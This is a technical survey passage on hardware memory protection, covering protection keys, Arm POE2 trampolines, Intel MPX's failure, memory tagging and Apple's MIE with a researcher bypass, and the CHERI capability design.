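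Sixteen keys are enough for a few components but not for a server that needs a separate domain for each of a thousand customers. Software can reuse keys, but then it has to edit the page-table entry of every page whose key changes. Arm's equivalent, the Permission Overlay Extension (POE), normally offers only eight keys, one of which is fixed. In *NANOZONE*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) supported more domains by adding slower kinds, which took about 80 times as long to switch. They grouped requests so that 97% of switches in one test used the fast kind. No commercial chip then had all the Arm features their design needed, so they used a simulator to check that it worked and other hardware to estimate its speed.

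Duy, Noh and colleagues (2023) used two other features, pointer signatures and short labels on blocks of memory, to build domains on Arm. Their system slowed NGINX by about 17%, several times as much as ERIM did. It enters the kernel on each switch and adds instructions to the program to check its pointers.

### A switch that depends on where the code is

The first version of POE has the same weakness as Intel's keys, because any code in the process can change the register that holds its access rights. Arm's second version, POE2, moves those rights into tables that only the operating system can edit. *Complets* (Sartakov, July 2026) analyses POE2 in detail and presents a way to program it.

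POE2 looks up permissions in tables using two numbers. One is the key of the page that contains the running code, so it changes when the program jumps to another component's code. The other, the thread index, is in a register that belongs to the current thread. Together they determine which memory the code may read, write or execute, and which values it may put in the thread index with a new instruction called TCHANGE. An attacker can run TCHANGE but can only set the thread index to values the tables allow, so nobody has to scan the program for stray copies of the instruction.

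No single instruction changes both numbers, so a thread moving between components must pass through an intermediate state with one old number and one new one. The operating system can make that state nearly useless for anything except completing the move.

POE2 still does not control where a permitted jump lands. If a decoder could jump directly into the browser's code, it could choose an address just after a security check. Sartakov therefore puts a small piece of trusted code, called a trampoline, between the components.

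Suppose a confined decoder has key 2 and thread index 2, and the trampoline has key 1 and thread index 1. To ask the browser for more data, the decoder jumps into the trampoline. The thread is now running code with key 1 but still has index 2. In this state, it can only jump back or use TCHANGE to set its index to 1. Once the index is 1, the trampoline can reach the protected memory where it saves the decoder's registers. It then changes the index to the browser's value and jumps to the routine that handles the request.

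The whole one-way transition takes about 75 instructions, probably many of them to save and load registers. It never enters the kernel, but the kernel has to set up the tables beforehand, which took about 300 new lines of code in Linux. Sartakov ran the prototype on a functional model, software that imitates what the processor does but not how long it takes, so there are no timings. He also warns against estimating them from the first version of POE. The speed will depend largely on how well real chips cache the new tables.

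### Hardware for WebAssembly

In 2023, a group that included several of RLBox's developers proposed a processor extension, Hardware-assisted Fault Isolation (HFI). A few new registers hold the limits of the memory regions the current sandbox may use, and the processor checks each address against those limits while the MMU translates it. The browser no longer has to reserve 8 gigabytes of addresses per sandbox, and programs with 64-bit addresses avoid the extra comparisons in software. The processor stores limits only for the running sandbox, so the number of sandboxes has no fixed maximum. HFI can also confine ordinary compiled programs, and it applies the limits during speculative execution, which SFI alone does not guarantee.

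The group tested HFI in a simulator and by imitating the new instructions on existing processors. Meanwhile, developers of WebAssembly runtimes have found new uses for features that processors already have. Wasmtime, a runtime for servers, can use protection keys to fit more sandboxes into a process. It places the memory of other sandboxes in the part of each reservation that would otherwise stay empty, and gives neighbouring sandboxes different keys. A stray access then reaches a page with the wrong key instead of an unmapped page, but it still causes a fault. With 15 keys available, the same addresses can hold up to 15 times as many sandboxes. The keys are safe here because the translator never produces a WRPKRU instruction for the confined program.

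### Proof instead of a boundary

If someone could prove that a decoder never misuses memory, the browser could call it directly, without checks or crossings. Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the proof for the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years. It also describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

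The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source code on generated inputs to find crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library in a particular way. Testing can show that the program didn't crash on the inputs it received, while the proofs cover every possible input up to a size limit. Claude wrote the proofs in the language of Rocq, a proof checker, which verified each one. Rocq would reject a proof with a mistake in it, so users don't have to trust Claude.

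EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project proved that, for each of 239 fuzz tests, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a model of how Linux behaves. The work took a few weeks.

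A browser may call library functions that the fuzz test never calls, or call the same functions in another order. It also runs code compiled for Intel or Arm processors, possibly by a different compiler. In the JPEG attack on Firefox, a second thread changes a value between two reads, which a proof about single-threaded programs doesn't cover. A proof that a decoder exits normally also doesn't show that it produces the right picture.

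Some of these gaps may close. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof covering a complete 64-bit x86 Linux program, including the standard C library built into it. x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V ones but far more widely used. Like Anthropic and Theorem, the team worked on machine code, which keeps the compiler out of the trusted computing base.

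The proofs are also very long. OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in Expat, one of the libraries that Firefox confines. Claude wrote patches for bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply to corrected versions rather than the code people were already running.

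A proof can pass its check and still prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to write, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. Programmers who write RLBox's checks on returned values face a similar problem.

When a library changes, its proof also has to be rechecked and may need rewriting, whereas a sandbox confines the new version as it did the old one, including any undiscovered bugs. But a sandbox depends on its own trusted code, and a proof about that code would protect every library inside. Sartakov assumes that the POE2 trampoline has no bugs. Proving this should be much easier than for a library of 18,000 instructions, because the trampoline has fewer than 100.

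## Intel MPX, bounds checking in hardware that was withdrawn

A sandbox limits the damage a faulty decoder can do, but the decoder can still write past the end of a buffer within the sandbox. Bounds checking prevents that write. The program records where each object in memory begins and ends, and compares every address with those limits before using it. Software tools could already do this, but they typically made C programs 50 to 150% slower, so developers used them mainly for testing.

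Intel announced Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), hardware for bounds checking, in 2013 and began selling processors with it in 2015. Linux Assembly's *Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) instructions set* lists low overhead for newly compiled code and compatibility with older software among its main aims. Developers would only have to recompile their code, and the recompiled program would still run on processors without MPX. By 2019, the main compiler that supported MPX had dropped it and Intel was leaving it out of new designs.

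### Following one pointer

*Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of an array of ten pointers, each 8 bytes long. Each pointer leads to an object that contains a 100-byte buffer and the object's length. A loop reads the length of each object in turn. If a bug makes the loop run an eleventh time, the program reads whatever follows the array and treats it as a pointer.

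MPX added four registers, each holding a lower and an upper bound. For an array of ten 8-byte elements, the compiler inserts an instruction that puts the array's limits, bytes 0 to 79, into one of these registers. Before each read from the array, two more instructions compare the address with the lower and upper bounds. A read of the eleventh element would cover bytes 80 to 87, so the second comparison fails and the processor raises an exception, which normally ends the program.

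A valid read returns a pointer to an object, and the program needs that object's bounds before it can read the length. MPX has only four bounds registers, so it keeps the bounds for other pointers in tables in memory. It uses the address where the program stored the pointer to find the right entry in two stages, much like a page walk on the 486.

Suppose that address is 5,242,960. Each bounds table covers 1,048,576 bytes, so the processor divides the address by this number and gets 5, with a remainder of 80. It finds the table by reading entry 5 of the bounds directory, a top-level list. Pointers take 8 bytes each, so it divides 80 by 8 and reads entry 10 of the table. This entry contains the object's lower bound, its upper bound and a copy of the pointer. Two more comparisons check the address of the length against these bounds, and the program can then read the length.

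With MPX, the program reads memory four times for each object instead of twice and makes four comparisons, unless the compiler can prove some of them unnecessary or move them out of the loop. A comparison takes about one cycle, but fetching bounds from the tables takes four to six even in good conditions. MPX had no equivalent of the TLB, so its tables competed with the program's data for space in the ordinary caches.

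The tables could also become very large. Each entry takes 32 bytes, so a data structure full of 8-byte pointers needs tables four times its size. The kernel could not reserve addresses for all the tables in advance, as WebAssembly does for its memory, because covering the 128 terabytes a program can address would take 512 terabytes of tables. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel(R) Memory Protection Extensions (MPX)* explains that the kernel therefore created each table when a program first needed it.

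### MPX against AddressSanitizer

Oleksenko and colleagues tested MPX with 38 benchmark programs on a 3.4 GHz Intel processor, using the two compilers that supported it, GCC and Intel's own. They compared it with AddressSanitizer, a Google tool that works entirely in software.

AddressSanitizer surrounds each object with a strip of forbidden memory and keeps a map of which bytes are forbidden. The compiler adds instructions that check the map before each memory access. The tool doesn't record which object a pointer belongs to, so it can miss an access that jumps over the strip and lands in another object. Its developers built it to find bugs during testing, and its debugging features could help an attacker on a live system.

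| | MPX, Intel's compiler | MPX, GCC | AddressSanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average running time | 1.47× | 2.52× | 1.55× |
| Average memory use | 2.1× | 1.9× | 2.8× |
| Programs that ran correctly | 30 of 38 | 33 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Test attacks that still worked | 0 of 34 | 0 of 64 | 12 of 64 |

So at best, MPX was about as fast as a tool that needed no special hardware. When MPX checked only writes, its slowdown fell to 19% with Intel's compiler and 30% with GCC, but an attacker could then read data beyond a buffer.

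MPX did give better protection when it worked. It could narrow a pointer's bounds to one field of an object, which let it catch an overflow from the 100-byte buffer into the length next to it. AddressSanitizer misses these overflows. The GCC version of MPX found six real bugs in the benchmark programs, including one previously unreported, while AddressSanitizer found three.

However, GCC's default settings let 41 of the 64 test attacks through. One cause was a bug that made the MPX version of a standard memory-copying function discard the bounds. A stricter setting avoided this bug but made 34 of the 38 benchmark programs fail, because pointers returned by unprotected libraries then had the wrong bounds.

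Results on real servers varied widely. The Apache web server kept about 95% of its speed with MPX, but the network was the bottleneck in that test. Apache's memory use rose from 9.4 to 120 megabytes. Memcached, which stores frequently used data in memory, handled only half as many requests with MPX, while AddressSanitizer barely slowed it. MPX raised Memcached's memory use from 73 to 352 megabytes, too much for the processor's caches to handle well.

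### Slow checks and slow lookups

With Intel's compiler, MPX added about 70% fewer instructions than AddressSanitizer did, yet programs ran at nearly the same speed with either. A processor core has several execution units that can work at once, but only one of them could calculate the address in a common form of MPX check. The core could do two reads in one cycle without checks, but needed four cycles for the same reads with their four checks. AddressSanitizer's ordinary instructions could use units that would otherwise have been idle.

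Checks of this kind add about 1.5 cycles per access, which is k in the earlier formula for isolation overhead. A 3 GHz core that makes 500 million checked reads a second would spend 25% of its time on the checks, not counting table lookups.

Accessing the bounds tables slowed programs more than the checks themselves. In small test programs, checks against bounds already in registers added about 50% to the running time. A program that constantly stored new pointers, and so kept writing to the tables, had a fivefold overhead.

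### Threads

MPX used one instruction to read a pointer and another to read its bounds from a table. If one thread reads a pointer to object A, and another thread replaces that pointer with one to object B and updates the table before the first thread reads the bounds, the first thread may check its pointer to A against the bounds of B. The check can then stop a correct program or miss an overflow from A into B.

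Oleksenko and colleagues wrote a program that produced both errors with both compilers. Modern C requires programmers to mark pointers that several threads change, and the test program didn't mark them, so its behaviour was already undefined. But the compilers also failed to protect pointers that were marked correctly. A lock around each pair of instructions would fix this but slow the program substantially. In an earlier version of the study, Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues (2017) saw no such errors in the multithreaded benchmarks, so the problem may have been rare in practice. But an attacker could try to cause it deliberately.

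### Freed memory

MPX checked whether an address was inside an object's bounds but not whether the object still existed. If a decoder frees a buffer and the browser then stores a password in the same memory, an old pointer to the buffer still passes every check.

AddressSanitizer often catches accesses to freed memory because it waits a while before letting that memory be reused. This delay can use a lot of memory. The web server Nginx needed 4.3 megabytes without protection, 18 with MPX and 380 with AddressSanitizer, or 24 with AddressSanitizer's delay turned off.

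### Programs that needed changes

Intel had promised that recompiling would be enough, but many C programs use memory in ways that MPX handled incorrectly. One old practice is to declare a one-item array at the end of an object, then allocate room for more items. MPX set the array's bounds to one item and raised a false alarm when the program used the second. This affected seven of the 38 programs, and a small edit fixed each one.

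Other programs would have needed substantial changes. One moved objects in memory and adjusted its pointers by adding an offset, so each pointer kept the bounds of the object's old location. Developers could turn off bounds narrowing to avoid some false alarms, but MPX then missed overflows from one field into another within the same object.

### Unprotected libraries

Most programs use libraries that someone else compiled, and Intel wanted protected programs to work with them. An unprotected library can change a pointer without updating the bounds table, so each entry includes a copy of the pointer. If the copy doesn't match the current pointer, MPX lets the pointer reach any address, on the assumption that unprotected code changed it.

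The program keeps running, but without protection. The 2017 version of the study found that the whole x264 video encoder used pointers without bounds, because the single function that allocated all its dynamic memory called a library function that MPX's supporting software did not cover. MPX also missed a known overflow in Nginx because it happened inside a library function for receiving network data. AddressSanitizer checked calls to that function and caught the overflow.

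As Intel promised, protected programs also ran on older processors, which ignore MPX instructions. But the instructions still took up time and cache space. On a processor without MPX, programs ran 15% slower when compiled with Intel's compiler and 60 to 90% slower with GCC, even though they got no protection.

### Withdrawal

Developers of LLVM, the other major free compiler project, discussed adding MPX checks in January 2016. David Chisnall, who also worked on CHERI, a rival design, pointed out that MPX was slower than software checks and unsafe with threads. He argued that it was useless for security because it let unmatched pointers through. Serebryany (2016), in *Intel MPX support (instrumentation pass similar to gcc's Pointer Checker)*, called MPX "a disaster" and saw no good reason to add it. He acknowledged his bias, having helped create AddressSanitizer, but Oleksenko and colleagues'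 measurements largely support him on speed.

GCC's developers started discussing the removal of MPX in 2017. Martin Liška posted a patch to remove it on 27 April 2018, and another developer approved the patch four days later, according to the thread quoted in *Remove MPX support* (Jelinek, 2018). GCC 9.1 came out without MPX in 2019.

On the day Liška posted his patch, Gleixner (2018), a maintainer of Linux's code for Intel processors, asked in *x86: The future of MPX* whether the kernel should keep its own MPX support. He passed on a complaint that Intel had not maintained MPX in GCC for two or three years. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, replied that there was little point in supporting MPX in the kernel if GCC did not.

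Hansen (2019), an Intel engineer, began removing MPX support from Linux in July 2019 with *x86: start the MPX removal process*. He wrote that MPX had failed to gain wide adoption, that Linux was the only mainstream operating system to support it widely, and that the benefits no longer justified the maintenance. He finished the removal in January 2020, for Linux 5.6. The kernel kept only the code for saving MPX registers, in case a virtual machine might use them. Intel lists MPX as removed from its processors from 2019 onwards. Schimpe (2024), in *gdb*, began retiring the MPX commands in GNU's debugger.

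The kernel developers said they removed MPX because it lacked compiler support and users; they did not cite the slowdown. But MPX's slowness and false alarms gave programmers little reason to use it, and Intel's neglect of MPX support in GCC made it harder to try. We can't tell from this history whether a well-maintained MPX would have survived.

### What a different design could fix

Several of these faults were specific to MPX. Oleksenko and colleagues estimated that letting a second execution unit handle checks might reduce the slowdown with Intel's compiler to below 20%. They also proposed adding a dedicated cache for bounds and using spare space in the table entries to detect pointers to freed memory. They didn't build or test any of this, and they expected the many extra instructions to remain the main source of overhead.

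CHERI avoids the separate table by storing bounds inside the pointer, so one instruction can move both and no other thread can see one updated without the other. This makes pointers larger, which changes the layout of a program's data. Intel kept bounds in separate tables so that pointers would stay the usual size and new code could share data with old libraries. MPX's slow lookups, races between threads and unchecked pointers all stem partly from that choice.

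Other difficulties affect bounds checking in general. Bounds take up memory wherever a program keeps them, and checking an object's limits doesn't show whether the object still exists. Any tool that gives each pointer exact bounds also has trouble with programs that break the rules of C. SoftBound, a research tool that keeps similar tables in software, ran only 7 of the 31 programs in the two more demanding benchmark suites, though some of the failures occurred because it was a prototype. AddressSanitizer ran every program, partly because it checks less. Memory tagging, which checks that a short label on a pointer matches the label on the memory it uses, is also a weaker check with lower overhead.

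MPX worked better for a purpose Intel had not intended, which was confining a component to one region of memory, as software fault isolation does. Several research groups used its check instructions this way. The bounds of a few regions fit in the four registers, so these systems didn't need the tables or a separate set of bounds for every pointer. When Intel withdrew MPX, they lost their hardware support too.

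## Memory tagging, from SPARC and Arm to Apple's always-on checks

MPX tried to record the exact limits of every object a pointer could reach. Memory tagging stores much less. The processor keeps a short number, the tag, for each small block of memory, and a pointer carries a copy of the tag in bits that its address doesn't need. When the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two numbers and raises an exception if they differ. (CHERI also has tags, but each is a single hidden bit that marks a pointer as genuine.)

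A tag doesn't record where an object ends, so tagging misses some errors that MPX could catch. But tagging avoids most of what made MPX slow and awkward. Apple has kept tag checks permanently on in the kernel of its new iPhones since September 2025.

### One buffer, two errors

Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), gives a 4-bit tag to each 16-byte block of memory, so there are 16 possible tags. Suppose an image decoder requests 40 bytes. The allocator, the code that assigns memory, rounds this up to three blocks, or 48 bytes, starting at address 1,600. It tags all three blocks with 5 and returns a pointer that holds the address and the tag. Another object starts at address 1,648, and the allocator gives it a different tag, say 9.

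A malformed picture now makes the decoder write past the end of its buffer. Writes to the last 8 of the 48 bytes go through because this padding has the same tag as the buffer, but no other object uses those bytes. When the decoder tries to write to address 1,648, the pointer's tag is still 5 but the memory's tag is 9, so the processor blocks the write, and the operating system can end the program.

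Next, suppose the decoder frees the buffer but mistakenly keeps its pointer. The allocator changes the tag of the three blocks from 5 to 12, and the browser then stores a password there. If the decoder uses its old pointer, the tags don't match and the processor stops it, catching a kind of error that MPX missed.

The tag is part of the pointer, so one instruction copies both and no other thread can change one without the other. Pointers also keep their usual size. For memory that comes from the allocator, only the allocator has to be changed to support tags, because the processor checks them during ordinary reads and writes. Existing libraries therefore get the same checks as new code without being recompiled, whereas MPX stopped checking a pointer once an unprotected library had changed it.

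Some programs still need porting. An Apple developer video covers code that uses a pointer's spare bits for its own purposes, and code that hashes, compares or does arithmetic on pointer values. With tagging, two pointers to the same address can have different values.

### One chance in 16

A 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes (128 bits) of memory adds 3.1% to the storage needed. Tags for all the memory in a phone with 8 gigabytes would take 256 megabytes.

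A pointer with a random tag passes the check one time in 16, or 6.25%. An attack that needs two independent guesses works one time in 256. Each wrong guess normally crashes the program, which may end the attack or alert someone. But if the program restarts by itself, the attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

p = 1 − (15/16)^n

An attacker who guesses a 4-bit tag at random has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 11 attempts. Tags are therefore weak protection for a service that restarts after every crash, unless someone notices the crashes.

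The allocator can always give neighbouring objects different tags rather than relying on chance, so that an overflow from one object into the next always meets a wrong tag. It can also change a block's tag whenever the program frees it, although the old tag may return after the block has been reused several times.

| Error | MPX, working as designed | 4-bit tags |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the next object | Caught | Caught if neighbours have different tags |
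| Stray access to a distant object | Caught | Caught about 15 times in 16 |
| Overflow from one field to another in the same object | Caught with narrowed bounds | Missed |
| Use of freed memory | Missed | Usually caught |
| Reading leftover data inside a valid buffer | Missed | Missed |

### Why tags don't separate components

Tagging catches memory errors inside a component, but it does not by itself isolate components from each other. MTE's instructions for reading and setting tags work in user mode, because allocators need them. An attacker who gets past the checks and runs their own code in the decoder can therefore look up the tag on the browser's password and make a pointer that matches. Intel's protection keys have a similar weakness.

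Duy and colleagues did build protection domains on Arm with the help of tags, but they needed several other mechanisms as well.

Tags can, however, make an existing isolation boundary more reliable. Tag checks inside the kernel make buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs there harder to exploit. Since process isolation depends on the kernel, this strengthens the boundary around every application without porting any of them.

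### From SPARC servers to Pixel phones

Oracle's SPARC server processors had memory tagging first, under the name Application Data Integrity (ADI). Serebryany (2019) wrote that ADI had been in mass-produced hardware since 2016. He contrasted ADI and Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) with most other hardware defences, which he argued stopped some attacks but did almost nothing against those that alter only a program's data.

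ADI also used 4-bit tags, but each covered 64 bytes, so the tags added only 0.8% to storage. The drawback is that larger blocks require more padding. A 20-byte object takes up 64 bytes under ADI but only 32 under MTE. In a program with many small objects, the padding can easily use more memory than the larger blocks save on tags.

Arm published MTE in 2019. It started as a tool for finding bugs, as the Wired report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Apple’s New Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains. When a program makes a bad memory access, it stops and the system logs what happened, so developers can find the fault. AddressSanitizer does a similar job in software, but its overhead is too high for a phone in daily use.

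Tagging still takes some time, because the processor has to fetch tags as well as data, and the allocator has to write new tags whenever the program allocates or frees memory. MTE therefore offers two ways of checking. In synchronous mode, the processor stops the program at the faulty instruction. In asynchronous mode, it records the mismatch and continues, and the kernel detects it later, typically when the program next enters the kernel. Asynchronous mode is faster because a write doesn't have to wait for its tag.

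The delay gives an attacker time to act. A program that makes 100,000 system calls a second enters the kernel every 10 microseconds on average. On a 3 GHz core, a corrupted program may keep running for 30,000 cycles in that time. Asynchronous checks are therefore good for finding bugs across millions of phones but a poor defence against an attacker who has planned for them.

Google's Pixel phones had MTE about two years before iPhones had tagging, but Google did not turn it on for everyone. In 2024 it offered MTE to members of its programme for high-risk users, according to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Pixel phones, was using this kind of protection before Apple, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025). A reader's comment on Schneier on Security says that GrapheneOS enables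 tagging by default for the kernel, system components and many apps, and that tagging soon exposed a memory bug in a Bluetooth component.

The same phones therefore had tagging off by default under one operating system and on under another. As with Site Isolation on Android, part of the reason was how much slowdown and how many crashes in faulty apps each operating system's developer was willing to impose on users.

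### Apple's allocators and tags

Apple studied MTE and decided the original design was too weak to use as a live defence. It worked with Arm on a revised specification, Enhanced MTE (EMTE), which came out in 2022. Apple released its own system, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air.

One weakness of the original MTE was that the hardware did not check accesses to untagged memory, including global variables, which often hold an application's settings and state. An attacker with a faulty pointer into tagged memory could redirect it to a global variable and change that variable unchecked. With EMTE, the attacker has to know the tag of the region the pointer came from. EMTE also supports only synchronous checks, according to Apple's *Operating system integrity*.

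MIE does as much as it can without tags. Apple's allocators sort objects by type and keep different types on different pages. An attacker might try to free a text buffer and have the system put a table of access rights in the same place, so that an old pointer to the text can alter the rights. This attack fails if text and access rights never share pages. Apple introduced such an allocator for the kernel in iOS 15 and one for applications in iOS 17, and says both run at least as fast as those they replaced.

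This works only down to the size of a page, which is 16 kilobytes on iOS. Hundreds of small objects of similar types can share one page, and page permissions can't separate them, so Apple uses tags for these objects. Large objects that fill several pages get page-level protection instead.

In the formula for isolation overhead, this lowers a, the number of checked accesses, before the chip designers try to reduce k, the extra cycles per check. Apple estimated how many tag checks its operating system would need and designed the A19 chip to handle them. Using software first also benefits older iPhones, which get the allocators even though their chips don't support tags.

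MIE protects the kernel and more than 70 system processes by default. Other companies' apps get the tag checks only if their developers opt in. Apple made the option available because attackers often get into phones through messaging and social media apps.

Apple reports "minimal performance impact" but gives no benchmark figure. It says it devoted more chip area, processor speed and memory for storing tags to MIE than it had ever devoted to security. Much of the overhead has therefore moved from running programs to the chip's design, where it affects price and performance for all buyers, whether or not their apps use tags. Comparing runs with the checks on and off would not capture all of this overhead, because a chip that gave up some speed to make room for tagging would be slower in both runs.

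Few other companies could have divided the work this way. Apple designs the processor, the kernel, the allocators and the main browser engine, so it could change them all together. Intel had to persuade outside compiler and kernel developers to maintain MPX, and they eventually stopped.

### Keeping the tags secret

With only 16 possible tags, the defence depends on attackers not knowing the right one. Testing a guess normally risks a crash, but speculative execution, which Spectre exploits, can remove that risk.

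A processor executing instructions speculatively may check a tag before it has determined whether the access will happen. If a matching tag produces different timing from a wrong one, an attacker can measure the difference. The processor discards the speculative work, so a wrong tag causes no crash and the attacker can try tags until one matches. With the correct tag, the real access passes every time instead of one time in 16.

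In 2024, researchers used an attack named TikTag to show that this was a practical problem. According to Apple's post, TikTag and a related attack, StickyTags, worked against MTE on Google's Pixel phones and could bypass it in Chrome and the Linux kernel. The tags still have some use because an attacker has to get suitable code to run on the phone, but web browsers routinely run code from strangers.

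Apple says it designed its chips so that tag values can't affect speculative execution. It also frequently reseeds the random number generator that chooses tags, so attackers can't predict them. A separate monitor with more privilege than the kernel protects the memory that stores the kernel's tags. When the kernel reads or writes memory for an application, it follows the same tag rules as the application. Otherwise, an application could pass the kernel a bad pointer and have it make the access, as in the confused deputy attacks on browsers.

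Spectre could still leak tags through ordinary software. Full protection would take too much processor time, so Apple limited how far each leak can reach. It estimates that this takes almost no processor time and that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code for a 95% chance of success. However, a single piece may be enough if it is connected to the bug the attacker is using.

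Apple's attack team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, at first on paper and later on prototype chips. It tried to rebuild earlier spyware attacks to work against MIE. Each attack used a chain of bugs, and the team couldn't restore any of the chains, even by swapping in new bugs. This is useful evidence about attacks designed for older phones, but weaker evidence about new attacks, because the team could test only the ideas it had.

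### Calif's bypass

In May 2026, eight months after MIE launched, the security firm Calif announced the first public exploit of macOS kernel memory on a Mac with MIE enabled. The exploit worked on Apple's M5 chip and macOS 26.4.1, and it let a user with no special privileges take full control of the machine. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) pointed out that the achievement was getting around MIE, since kernel exploits are not new.

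*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) described the two bugs in July, after Apple had fixed them in macOS 26.6. Both were in code that connects a Mac to network file servers. In one, a malicious server could answer a request with the wrong kind of reply. The kernel relied on the reply's label, so it treated its own record of the request as a different type of object and used a number in the record as a memory address. In the other, the kernel set aside a large buffer for data from a server. If the server sent nothing, the kernel still gave the program the whole buffer, including any earlier data left in that memory.

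Tags don't detect the initial error in either bug, because the kernel reads an object it is allowed to read and stays within that object's limits. The hardware would still have checked the false address from the first bug wherever it pointed to tagged memory. Leaked kernel memory may help an attacker pass that check, because any pointers in it include their tags.

Calif also described the exploit as "data-only", meaning it changes the kernel's data without redirecting its code. Apple's chips sign many code pointers to stop attackers from redirecting programs, but that defence does not cover all data.

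An Apple spokesperson said the company was reviewing Calif's report, according to Private DevOps (2026). Calif planned to present the full exploit at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026 and to publish its complete technical report afterwards.

A different Calif discovery shows another way past the tags. macOS keeps records of users' privileges in a protected area that only one small routine may change. MIE had moved trust into that routine, but an arithmetic error in the routine's own checks let an attacker's data spill into a neighbouring record and give the attacker administrator rights. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026) quotes an analysis by the security blog ironPeak, which found that the tag was correct throughout. Apple had fixed this bug earlier, in macOS 26.5, and ironPeak says it was not part of the MIE bypass.

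### Five days of work

Blazakis and colleagues took about five days to get from finding the bugs to a polished exploit. They used Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model then available only to selected users. Calif says the model helped throughout. It found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past MIE still required human experts.

The five-day figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the same team would have needed on a Mac without MIE. It sounds short, given that Apple aimed to make attacks much more expensive, but the team was unusually skilled and the attack had to start from a program already running on the Mac. Breaking into an iPhone through a message, as spyware companies do, takes more steps. Calif wrote that MIE was never meant to be impossible to evade.

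Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, tried to repeat the work with an AI agent using Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The agent started from Calif's two published bugs. After five days it could read and change parts of kernel memory, but it had not gained full control. The agent ran mostly in a virtual machine, and its main difficulty was finding the kernel's location in memory, which macOS randomises each time it starts. The result therefore doesn't show that tags stopped it.

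The larger change is in how many bugs attackers can find. A defence that blocks most memory errors works best when attackers know of few. If AI models can find many more, attackers can look for the rare ones that tags miss, such as an overflow from one field of an object into another. Calif says it reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July 2026. The same models can help defenders find and fix bugs, as with Anthropic's proofs, so it isn't clear which side gains more.

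### Tagging on PCs

Intel and AMD processors do not yet have memory tagging. In August 2025, the two companies said they were working on a shared design called ChkTag. Evangelista presented Intel's outline of it that October in *ChkTag*. The design would detect overflows and uses of freed memory in applications, kernels, hypervisors and the firmware that starts a computer. Intel said it was building the checks in hardware because software tools such as AddressSanitizer are too slow for everyday use.

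ChkTag differs from Arm's scheme in two ways that affect overhead. Developers could choose which memory accesses to check, instruction by instruction, so they could skip code in a safe language such as Rust and check a C library in the same program. ChkTag would also store its tags in virtual memory, which the operating system can often allocate only as programs need it, so a computer that made little use of tagging would not have to set aside 3% of its memory.

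Both choices slightly resemble those in MPX, which also relied on compilers to place its checks and on the kernel to supply memory for its tables on demand. A tag is far smaller than an MPX table entry, so the memory problem should be much less severe, but ChkTag will still need good compiler and operating system support. MPX was Intel's alone, whereas AMD has also agreed to ChkTag's design and lists it among the features the companies plan to standardise.

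In *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (July 2026), Intel used a new name, Memory Tagging Technology, and said the full specification would come later in the year. Intel's manual of instructions for future processors (Intel, 2026) listed no tagging instructions among its additions up to June. The companies have not committed to a date for chips, and Shilov expected the chips to take several years (*AMD and Intel celebrate first anniversary of x86 alliance*).

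Until then, PCs have defences that act later in an attack. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) keeps a second, protected copy of each return address, which is where a program resumes after finishing a function. If an overflow changes the ordinary copy, the two no longer match and the processor stops. Intel added support for this to the FreeBSD kernel and tested it against an exploit for a flaw that Mythos had found. The exploit worked with CET off and failed with it on. The test used a Core Ultra Series 3 processor, whose new kernel entry method, FRED, makes this protection easier to use inside a kernel.

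CET reacts only when an attacker uses an overflow to redirect the program, so it doesn't stop data-only attacks like Calif's, which never redirect it. Tags can stop some data-only attacks at the first bad access, and this is the main benefit they would bring to PCs.

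## CHERI, hardware-enforced bounds and permissions on pointers

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a region of memory and specifies what its holder may do there. This protection doesn't depend on a secret, whereas an attacker can guess a 4-bit memory tag, and code inside one component can read the tags on another component's memory. Capabilities can both catch memory errors inside a component and keep components apart.

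### Inside a capability

On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer, plus one hidden bit. The draft standard from RISC-V International (2024), which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, specifies these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Address | The place in memory the pointer refers to, as in an ordinary pointer |
| Bounds | The lowest address the holder may use and the first address past the end |
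| Permissions | What the holder may do with the memory, such as read, write or execute it |
| Type | Zero for a usable capability, another number for a sealed one |
| Validity bit | One bit, outside the other 128, that marks the capability as genuine |

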